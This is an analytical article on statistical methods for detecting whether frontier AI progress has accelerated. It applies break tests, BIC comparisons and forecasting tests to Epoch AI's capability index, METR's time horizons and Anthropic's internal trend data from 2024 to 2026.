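In the invented series with 2-point noise, splitting the line at the right date lowers the first term by 16.0. The split adds two coefficients and a break date, so the penalty rises by 3 × ln 16, or 8.3, and the total for two lines is 7.7 lower than for one. With 4-point noise, the first term falls by 7.1, so the total for two lines is 1.2 higher. If the analyst forgets to count the break date as a fitted quantity, the penalty rises by only 5.5, and two lines have the lower total even with 4-point noise.

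A BIC comparison always favors one model but doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, so even counting the break date as a parameter may not be enough to guard against false alarms. For the performance multiplier on TasteVal, the largest F of 7.2 implies that two lines would beat one by about 4 points of BIC, but the bootstrap found that chance would produce an F at least that large 12% of the time.

BIC can also compare a straight line with curves. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, fitted both to 672 months of data from each of five temperature datasets, after allowing for El Niño and solar activity. Depending on the dataset, a quadratic had a better BIC than the straight line by 41 to 106 points, and than a more gently accelerating curve, based on t log t, by 8 to 22 points. When Vera-Valdés extended the two curves to 2050, their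 95% bands overlapped at every date, so the quadratic's better fit to past data did little to show which forecast to believe.

### Testing curves on data they have not seen

An expanding-window test compares trends by how well they forecast. The analyst fits several candidate trends to the scores of the first few AI models, predicts the next model's score, records each trend's error, then adds that score to the data and repeats. The analyst chooses the trend with the smallest typical error. A flexible curve gets no advantage from bending towards the latest score, because the analyst records its error on that score before fitting the curve to it.

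Suppose we predict each score in the invented series from a line fitted either to all earlier scores or to only the latest four. With 2-point noise, the typical (root mean square) error for the seven surge scores is 4.5 points for the full-history line and 3.3 for the four-score line. The four-score line does better because it adjusts to the new pace within a year.

With 4-point noise, the typical errors are 6.1 points for the long line and 6.4 for the short one. The long line now forecasts better even though its slope is wrong, because a slope estimated from four noisy scores varies widely. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't prove that a trend describes the true pace. With only seven forecasts, one unusual model can also change which line does better. If most of the forecasts come from before a surge, the test will favour whichever line worked better then.

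Analysts can also use expanding windows to repeat a significance test as new data arrive, which creates the same problem as searching over dates. Vera-Valdés tested for acceleration in temperatures from 1970 to 1990, then extended the data one month at a time to the end of 2025, running 432 tests per dataset. In the GISTEMP dataset, the ordinary p-value for the t log t curve stayed below 5% from March 2016. After correction for the repeated testing, the first significant result came in September 2023.

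The correction delayed detection by six to seven and a half years in three datasets and removed it in the other two. An analyst who reruns a break test after every AI release and announces a speed-up the first time p falls below 5% needs a similar correction.

### How often do these methods raise false alarms on AI data?

Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. The capabilities of the simulated models rose at about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. One example had 600 models over ten years, with noise of 0.05 units (about a month of progress at the original rate), and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate.

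Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores within set limits, such as 5% to 95%. They re-estimated the models' capabilities from these scores alone, as they would with real models. They then fitted a trend with one breakpoint, focusing on the frontier models and estimating the breakpoint's date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

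When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and that the method never misses a real acceleration. If the method reports an acceleration, the probability that it is real is only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%.

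The fast detection and the false alarms probably have the same cause. A threshold on the slope ratio doesn't account for the ratio's uncertainty, so a few high scores soon after a candidate date can trigger it whether or not the pace has changed. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases for further investigation. In their summary on Epoch AI's website, they describe detection within two to three months as reliable and don't mention the false-alarm rate. On real data, the method put a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2.

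### How uncertain is the date of a break?

TasteVal's main measure, the compute multiplier, shows a much clearer break than its performance multiplier. The compute multiplier is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed, so a multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much. Jaffe and Sherburn found a sup-F of 26.5, with a bootstrap p-value below 0.001. The best break date was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards.

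The uncertainty estimates come from 1,000 bootstrap draws. Each draw resampled the eight tasks and then the runs within each task, and recalculated every model's multiplier. The choice of tasks matters a lot because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

The turning point was the December date in only 48% of the draws, the release of GPT-5.4 in 20%, and another nearby release, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.7, in most of the rest. So the evidence against a single straight line is strong, but the choice of GPT-5.2 as the turning point is much less certain.

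Uncertainty about the date also makes the new pace less certain. If every draw uses the December date, the 95% interval for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. If the date is estimated separately for each draw, the interval widens to 1.7 to 5.0 months. The difference at the fast end is large over a year, since a doubling time of 2.3 months means growth of about 37-fold, while 1.7 months means about 133-fold. An analyst who picks the date from the data and then treats it as known leaves out the possibility of this faster growth.

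The earlier doubling time is even less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months. The finding of a break was fairly robust, though. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest models, 82% of the draws still showed a break, and at least 91% did under every other variation they tried. But the performance multiplier, calculated from the same runs, showed no significant break and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The tests therefore detected a change in how quickly models reached a result, but no clear change in how good their final results were.

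### When the true trend is a smooth curve

A break test compares one straight line with two, so it can reject the single line even when there is no break. Vera-Valdés proves that if the true trend is a smooth, accelerating curve, such as a quadratic or t log t, a standard break test will almost certainly report a break once the series is long enough.

The proof starts from the share of the single line's squared residuals that a split removes. If this share is ρ, the Chow formula becomes

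F = ((n − 4)/2) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

If the true trend is straight, splitting the fitted line removes only a little noise. The share ρ shrinks as the series gets longer, so F stays bounded. If the trend is accelerating, the later line is steeper than the earlier one at every permitted split date, even those far from the best one. A single line can't match both slopes, so at each of these dates ρ stays above some fixed positive value and F grows with n.

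When data follow a quadratic without noise, fitting separate lines to the two halves removes 94% of the squared residuals left by a single line, and splitting after the first quarter removes 76%. If there is enough noise that the bend accounts for only a fifth of the single line's squared residuals, a split in the middle removes 19% of them (ρ = 0.19). Ignoring chance variation, F is then about 1.4 with 16 scores, 5.3 with 50 and 22.6 with 200, so the apparent evidence for a break grows with the number of scores even though the underlying curve is the same smooth quadratic.

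If the data follow a quadratic, the best-fitting break date is the middle of the series. For a series from 2020 to 2026, the estimated break will tend to fall in 2023, and if the analyst drops the first two years, it will tend to move to 2024. The analyst can therefore check a break by changing where the series starts or ends, because the date of a real corner should stay about the same. With few models, however, noise may also move the estimated date.

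A significant break therefore shows that one straight line fits poorly, but it doesn't show that anything happened on the chosen date. This is also true of the compute multiplier on TasteVal, whose residuals from a single line are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Either a sudden change in December 2025 or a gradual acceleration would produce that pattern.

Vera-Valdés recommends testing for curvature directly, by adding a curved term to the line and checking whether its coefficient is positive. This avoids inventing a date when the trend changed, but it doesn't identify the curve's shape. When Vera-Valdés estimated the curved term's exponent from the data, values from 2 to 8 fitted almost equally well. The sum of squared residuals varied by at most 2.2% across that range in any dataset, even with 672 months of data.

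### What about ten models?

A frontier series often has only about ten models. Suppose the invented index has ten quarterly scores with 2-point noise, and the analyst knows in advance that any change came after the fifth. If the old pace was 8 points a year, the estimated new pace has to reach about 17 points a year for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The true new pace has to reach about 20 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the scores jump but the pace stays the same, the estimated jump has to exceed 6 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace, to be significant.

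Ten models can be enough to detect a large change in the middle of the series, particularly if the date of the change comes from outside the data. They are much less useful for a moderate speed-up. If the true pace doubled from 8 to 16 points a year, typical 95% intervals would be about 2 to 14 for the old pace and 10 to 22 for the new one. The ratio of the new pace to the old could then be anything from below 1 to well above 5, and searching the same data for the date would add more uncertainty.

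Ten models are also too few to tell a corner from a curve unless the bend is very sharp. In the invented series of 16 scores, which does have a corner, a quadratic came within 1.4 points of every noise-free score, which is less than the noise in a single score.

Waiting for four more quarterly scores would narrow the uncertainty about the new pace from about ±6.2 to ±2.3 points a year, but the uncertainty about the old pace would only fall from ±6.2 to ±5.6. To estimate the slope ratio precisely, the analyst would also need more scores from before the change, which could come from testing older models that nobody measured at the time.

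## Did frontier AI progress speed up in 2024?

Frontier AI progress probably sped up in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. Analysts using two different measures found faster progress starting that year, and the record-setting models of early 2026 were close to the faster trend. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because the trend before 2024 is estimated from only a few models and critics suspect that part of the apparent change comes from the measures themselves.

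### The first signs

The first sign of a speedup came from one model, o3. Kwa and colleagues found that its time horizon lay above the trend line through METR's whole series (p = 0.006), and that it stayed above the line when they scored the tasks differently. They took this as a hint that progress since 2024 might be faster. But one model above the line is weak evidence of a lasting change, because a one-off jump would look the same.

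An independent analyst then compared fitting one line and two lines to the frontier models in METR's data. Two lines had the better BIC, with the faster trend starting around February or March 2024. The analyst repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time dropping a random 20% of the models, and concluded that two lines still fitted better. Half of the estimated break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. This method tests whether the result depends on a few models, but not how often chance alone would make a straight trend appear to bend this much.

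Ho and colleagues found a similar break in benchmark scores. In their data, frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, the 1.95 ratio mentioned earlier. They noted that METR's doubling time had fallen from about seven months to four, which makes growth 1.75 times as fast.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the ECI with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. It fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint and searched 5,000 possible dates. The best was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. (The headline figure is a 90% acceleration, which may date from before a small correction to the method.)

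This result is not independent of the previous one, because Ho and colleagues also used Epoch AI's benchmark data. Their two slopes convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year, so the two analyses give nearly the same estimates.

The statistical case for this break is moderate. The two-line fit had a BIC of 47.0, which is 3.4 points better than the one-line fit's 50.4. On TasteVal, which also had 17 frontier models, chance produces a difference of about 4 points 12% of the time when the analyst searches for the break date. The TasteVal fit has a different form, so that percentage doesn't apply exactly here, but it is a reason for caution. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and two lines had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples.

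The 90% intervals are wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. In METR's series, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024. Both estimated dates are in 2024, about six months apart.

### How fast was progress before 2024?

Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 |
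| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |

The record rose by 22 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4 and by less than one point in the following year. The old pace of 8.3 points a year therefore averages fast and very slow periods, and progress never stayed at that pace for long.

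The result depends heavily on how far back the data go. The next table shows the two lines refitted to Epoch AI's scores from three starting dates, with the breakpoint kept at 8 April 2024.

| First model in the fit | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

The new pace hardly changes, but the ratio more than triples. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. The speed-up still appears without them, but its size changes substantially.

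Progress may instead have paused for a year after GPT-4 and then resumed its earlier pace. A line through the first five models alone rises by 14.6 points a year, about as fast as the frontier has risen since the break. But the early scores are too uncertain to be strong evidence for this. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110 and Megatron-Turing NLG's from 94 to 127. Gopher also counts as a record only because the data start with it.

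A single line fitted to all 17 records rises by 10.9 points a year. The recent pace is only 1.4 times as fast as that line, because the line already includes the faster period.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It compares eight curves by how well they forecast later models, using four measures of capability:

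- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock competition
- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

A change in how often developers release models can look like a change in the pace of progress, so Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. The first version includes only the models that set a record. The second includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third assigns each day the best score so far. The fourth fills in the days between records with straight lines, so that a burst of small releases doesn't count as faster progress. The main conclusions were the same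 in all four.

The eight curves, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, were:

| Curve | Formula or method | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | The two groups can differ in level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint, whichever has the better BIC | The pace changes at most once |
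| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window test. The first forecasts used data up to June 2024 for the ECI and up to January 2024 for METR's series. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their typical error in forecasting the following six months.

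It then checked how stable the ranking was by dropping one observation at a time from the series of individual models, and a continuous block of 10% of the data from the daily series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves.

On the ECI, METR's series and the mathematics index, the single line did clearly worse than curves that allow for a speed-up. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, however, the single line did best.

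### Why the new growth rate stayed uncertain

On each of the three accelerating measures, several other curves forecast nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. One reason is that six months is too short to distinguish curves that diverge widely later. In the invented series of 16 scores, the true line and the fitted quadratic differ by about 2 points six months after the last score, which is roughly the noise in a single model's score, but by about 12 points after two years.

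The stability check is also easy to pass when there are few models. With fewer than 20 observations, each trial makes up more than 5% of the total, so a curve is included in the best-performing set if dropping just one model puts it ahead.

On the ECI, the forecasts begin two months after the estimated break, so nearly all of them cover the faster period. This is a fair way to choose a curve for future forecasts, but it gives little information about the pace before 2024. When Epoch AI chose the candidates, it also knew that reasoning models had done well. This gave the reasoning split an advantage, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that.

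The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models looks less clear-cut in newer data. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. But the record scores among non-reasoning models don't follow a straight line. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above the fitted line, Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 below it, and GPT-4.5 is 2.1 above it, which is the pattern expected when a straight line is fitted to a trend that bends.

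The slow pace of non-reasoning models comes mostly from GPT-4, which is alone at the start of the series and so has a high leverage (0.68) on the fitted trend. Without it, the trend through the other nine non-reasoning records rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and reasoning models improve 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models instead of 2.2 times. GPT-4's score is correct, and progress really was slow in the year after it. But non-reasoning models were improving quickly by the spring of 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out in September.

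### How general is the speed-up?

The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that developers have deliberately worked on these subjects and that a computer can easily check the answers. This makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The ECI covers a wider range of tasks than the other two measures, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning too.

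WeirdML V2 also involves programming, but its scores show no clear speedup. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual rules explain the difference. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so even a large change could go unnoticed. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress on this benchmark stayed steady.

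### Does the bend come from the scale?

Some critics doubt that the ECI can show a change of pace at all. Benchmark results show fairly clearly which of two models is better, but the estimated size of the gap between them depends on the S-shaped curve that the index assumes for every benchmark. Other curves could fit the results about as well.

Rescaling the scores can remove the break completely. The two fitted lines meet at a score of about 129. If each point below 129 counted as 1.85 points, every model would keep its rank, but the two lines would become one straight line. The claim that progress sped up therefore assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

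Critics say the agreement between the ECI and METR's series is less reassuring than it would normally be, because the two measures may share a flaw. Each joins an older, easier set of tests to a newer, harder one. Ho and colleagues list 17 benchmarks from November 2023 or earlier and 22 from April 2024 or later, which is one more in total than the 38 they say they used. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. If the mix of tests shifted towards what the newest models do best, the ECI would show a speed-up even if general progress was steady.

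The newer benchmarks may also separate models more sharply. One critic estimates that their slopes, the α in the ECI formula, are on average about 1.5 times as large as those of older benchmarks. A model that starts at a score of 50% and gains one unit of capability reaches 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 82% on one with a slope of 1.5. An analyst who wrongly assumed a slope of 1 for the second benchmark would read its result as a gain of 1.5 units. The ECI corrects for this by estimating each benchmark's slope, as long as the estimates are good and all benchmarks share the same type of curve, but it can't correct for a change in what the benchmarks test.

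METR's task set combines single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with longer software tasks that start at about a minute. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the two groups. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster once models had moved past the short ones.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, far beyond the join, and the faster growth came later. In the METR results that Epoch AI reproduces, which use the original tasks, the best horizon rose about sevenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, which reached 39 minutes, and about sevenfold again in the next 11 months, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

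This is harder to dismiss given Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, because the first of those two rises in time horizon should have been the easier one. METR's series therefore gives some support to a real speed-up, although the uncertainty intervals around individual horizons are wide.

The objection is harder to answer for the ECI. One possible check is to refit the index with other common curves in place of the S-shaped one. Another is to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, so that nobody could have designed the tests around its strengths. The April 2026 study varied the data and the trend, but not these parts of the index.

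The critic who estimated the slopes expects the speed-up to survive the first check and to shrink only a little under the second. In the critic's view, passing would not prove that the scale is right, because it is hard to tell a distorted scale from a real change using the data alone. Failing would be much more informative, because the case for a speed-up in the ECI would be much weaker if the bend disappeared under another reasonable curve.

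WeirdML V2 shows no bend, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Critics would expect that result because it is a single benchmark with no join between old and new tests, but unusual rules or too little early data would also explain it.

### Has the faster pace lasted?

A break estimated from past data is more convincing if the line after the break also predicts the scores of later models. The last record in Epoch AI's two-line fit was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Five more models set records by June 2026, which allows a simple out-of-sample test. The table compares their scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data with the predictions of the steeper line and of a single line fitted to all 17 earlier records.

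| Model | Release | Score | Steeper line | Single line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.3 | 151.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 153.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.9 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.9 |

The steeper line is never off by more than 1.5 points, while the single line is 3 to 6 points too low. At the pace from before April 2024, the index would only have reached about 147.5 by June 2026. The scores come from a newer edition of the index, but most record-setting models from 2023 to 2025 changed by less than a point in it. The steeper line's close fit is good evidence that the change was lasting and not a one-off jump. It doesn't rule out the critics' objection that the scale is stretched, since that would affect the newer scores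 too.

Epoch AI describes the advance since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September 2026, 12 weeks after it set the record, which left the record 2.7 points below the trend line. A wait of that length is weak evidence against the trend, because nearly 15 weeks passed between the records set by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Progress may have sped up again within this period. The seven reasoning records up to October 2025 rise by 12.7 points a year, and the six from November 2025 to June 2026 rise by 17.4. But a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.1, and correcting for choosing the date after seeing the scores would raise it. A single steady pace since September 2024 therefore still describes the frontier as a whole adequately.

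## Were Anthropic's gains since late 2025 one jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since late 2025, and a single jump no longer explains the gain well. In April 2026, a jump was the more natural explanation because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far above the old trend and the next release was back near it. The models Anthropic finished later in the year fit a faster trend better, but it is still unclear whether the faster trend accounts for the whole gain or whether part of it came from a jump in the spring.

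### The slope ratio in the Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the model's system card, it checked whether progress had sped up by fitting a two-piece line to its frontier models' AECI scores. The breakpoint for the slope ratio is the date of a chosen earlier model, according to hugobowne's unofficial notes on the card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

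The card gave results for more than one breakpoint, and they differ widely.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later slope. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only frontier model after the break, and the later slope depends on that one score. Because Anthropic announced the two models only 61 days apart, each point of error in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope between them by 6 points a year. An error of four or five points, about what Anthropic's interval for Claude Opus 5 allows, would change it by 24 to 30 points a year.

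Moving the breakpoint back to Opus 4.5 more than doubles the interval, to 134 days, and adds Opus 4.6 to the later segment. Each point of error in Mythos Preview's score then matters less than half as much. The lower ratio is therefore more trustworthy, although it still depends on very few models.

The higher ratio is hard to believe as a lasting pace. At 67 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain more in one year than the roughly 58 points the public ECI frontier gained from December 2021 to June 2026. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make the pace doubtful anyway. As with the invented index, the fit treats a single jump as ongoing growth.

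### Why it first looked like a jump

Claude Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview. For the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the eight frontier models up to and including Opus 4.6 and extended it forward. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the error of the old trend.

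A 5.8-point gap is surprising only if the eight earlier models followed the line closely. If they were evenly spaced in time and their typical distance from the line was below about 1.9 points, the prediction-interval formula puts Mythos Preview outside the 95% range. The blogger thezvi described the earlier trend as remarkably clear in *Claude Mythos #3*, so Mythos Preview was probably a real departure from it. But that is only weak evidence about how later models would score.

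The simplest explanation for the gains was that Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and larger models tend to score higher. thezvi argued that Mythos Preview performed about as well as expected for its size and date, and that the real change was Anthropic's ability to train such a large model usefully. On this view, Opus and Mythos models follow roughly parallel trend lines, with the Mythos line higher, and the frontier jumped when Anthropic began building Mythos models, while the rate of improvement along each line stayed the same.

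This differs slightly from an ordinary level shift, because Opus 4.7 came after the jump but stayed near the old trend line. The frontier shifted because the frontier series switched from one model family to another.

Under two other explanations, the trend also wouldn't change lastingly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that a single result could be a fluke and should barely move the best estimate of a trend. He also suggested that Anthropic might have increased its training compute unusually sharply for Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use, a hint that it was about five times larger. A company can bring future gains forward with such an increase, but it can't repeat one every few months.

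However, Opus 4.7 was only weak evidence against a faster pace. Even if Mythos Preview was helping Anthropic's researchers work faster, nine days was far too short for the effect to appear in another finished model. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, but thezvi expected any effect to take a few more months to show.

The two cards also give slightly different figures for the size of the surprise. A slope of 67.4 points a year over 61 days is a gain of 11 points over Opus 4.6. The figures in the Opus 4.7 card imply a gain of about 8, if Opus 4.6 was on the trend line. The earlier slope also differs, at 15.7 points a year in one card and 13.6 in the other. Anthropic may have re-estimated the scores, changed the set of models or used a different date for Mythos Preview. Any of these would make a ratio based on one late model less reliable.

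### Why Opus 4.7 could not change the ratio

Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio. Anthropic calculates the ratio only from the frontier series, which excludes Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the old trend keeps its slope of 13.6 points a year and the later line starts from it on the date of Opus 4.6. With only Mythos Preview after the break, the later slope is about 48 points a year, and the ratio of the later slope to the old one is 3.6. Adding Opus 4.7 would lower the later slope to about 32 points a year and the ratio to 2.3.

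Leaving Opus 4.7 out is reasonable if the aim is to measure the best Anthropic can do. But counting only record-setting models makes the ratio respond unevenly to new evidence. A strong model raises it immediately, while weaker models released afterwards don't lower it, and a long wait for the next record has no effect until that record arrives. In April 2026, the ratio therefore couldn't show whether Mythos Preview was the first model on a steeper line or a single high point, and only further records could settle that.

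### What METR found in November

Those records came partly from models that Anthropic had not released. METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The ratio of 1.9 given earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from this assessment.

The steeper line on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier line, which must therefore rise by about 15. Anthropic had estimated nearly the same slopes seven months earlier from far fewer models: 28.8 and 15.5, in the first row of the Mythos Preview card. If Mythos Preview had been an isolated high score, the later slope should have fallen as new models were added. It stayed close to 29, which is good evidence that the faster pace lasted. This isn't a strict out-of-sample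 test, because Anthropic re-estimates AECI scores as new results come in.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader, less precise judgement that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to check success.

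The two estimates measure slightly different things. The 1.9 is an average on one index over the year since October 2025, and its interval covers the statistical uncertainty in that fit. The judgement concerns the pace at the end of that year and also draws on internal evidence other than benchmark scores. Its range is wider partly because METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret that evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had at first considered a marked speed-up unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

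Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. The AECI graph is the main trend evidence that outsiders can examine.

### The unreleased models

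METR gives the newest unreleased models the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. METR also lists an older model, Unreleased 2022.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had reported a ratio of about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher ratio to the newer unreleased models in its data. If the earlier slope stayed at about 15 points a year, the later slope rose from about 26 to 29. That increase is small compared with METR's interval, so it is not good evidence of a further acceleration between the two publications.

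METR uses the same models to answer the single-jump explanation. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a step up at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, because scores kept rising quickly after the step.

The difference should have become visible by the autumn. The next table shows, in rounded figures, how far above the old line a new frontier model would be under each explanation. The first explanation assumes a jump of 6 points in April 2026 and an unchanged pace of 15 points a year. The second assumes that the pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025.

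| Date | Excess after a single jump | Excess with a faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 7 |
| July 2026 | 6 | 10.5 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 14 |

The AECI scores predicted by the two explanations differ by only one point in April, much less than the uncertainty in a single score, but by 8 points in October.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean an unchanged pace. This is weaker evidence against a jump than it appears, because a two-piece line treats a jump as growth. If the old pace continued and scores jumped by 6 points halfway through the later year, the fitted ratio would be about 1.45, close to the bottom of METR's interval. This assumes that the scores are numerous and evenly spaced, and that the later line has to start where the old one ends.

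The jump, however, would have to be about 12 points to produce a ratio of 1.9, roughly twice the distance by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old line. A jump with no change of pace also predicts a nearly constant ratio during this period, 1.44 after nine months and 1.45 after twelve. Adding newer models should therefore have barely changed the estimate, but it went up. With so few models, neither point is decisive, but together they make a jump alone unlikely.

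Some of the unreleased models may add less information than separate models would. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong reader dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date on METR's graph as a model Anthropic released, and inferred that each pair shares the same initial training. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. If this inference is right, each pair is closer to one observation than to two, because anything unusual about the shared training affects both scores.

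The date assigned to each model can also affect the slope. A finished model may wait weeks or months for release, so plotting it by the end of its training moves it to the left. At 29 points a year, a six-week difference corresponds to 3.3 points. A fair comparison should use the same kind of date for old and new models, because using early dates for only the newest models would make the later line too steep. The shared dates that dprkay noticed suggest that METR gave at least some unreleased models the same dates as related public models.

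If METR's earlier line includes Unreleased 2022, that model could affect the line's slope, because an isolated early model has high leverage, as GPT-4 did among the non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's data. The model would flatten the line and raise the ratio if it was strong for its time, and do the opposite if it was weak.

### Other lines through the same graph

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different models and different lines. The reader's concern was that METR's trend lines present one interpretation strongly when the points might support others. The next table compares METR's fit with the main alternatives.

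| Fit | Result | Implied change |
|---|---|---|
| All models, with a change of slope in October 2025 (METR) | Slope ratio of 1.9 | A faster pace |
| Public models only (thezvi's reading) | A step at Mythos Preview, with little clear change in pace otherwise | Possibly only a jump |
| Opus models, plus two older Sonnet models (dprkay) | Later slope of 34.8 points a year | A faster pace among smaller models |
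| Jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope (dprkay) | Later slope 1.63 times the earlier one | A jump and a faster pace |
| The same jump, with the new slope starting ten weeks later (dprkay) | Later slope 1.69 times the earlier one | A jump and a faster pace |
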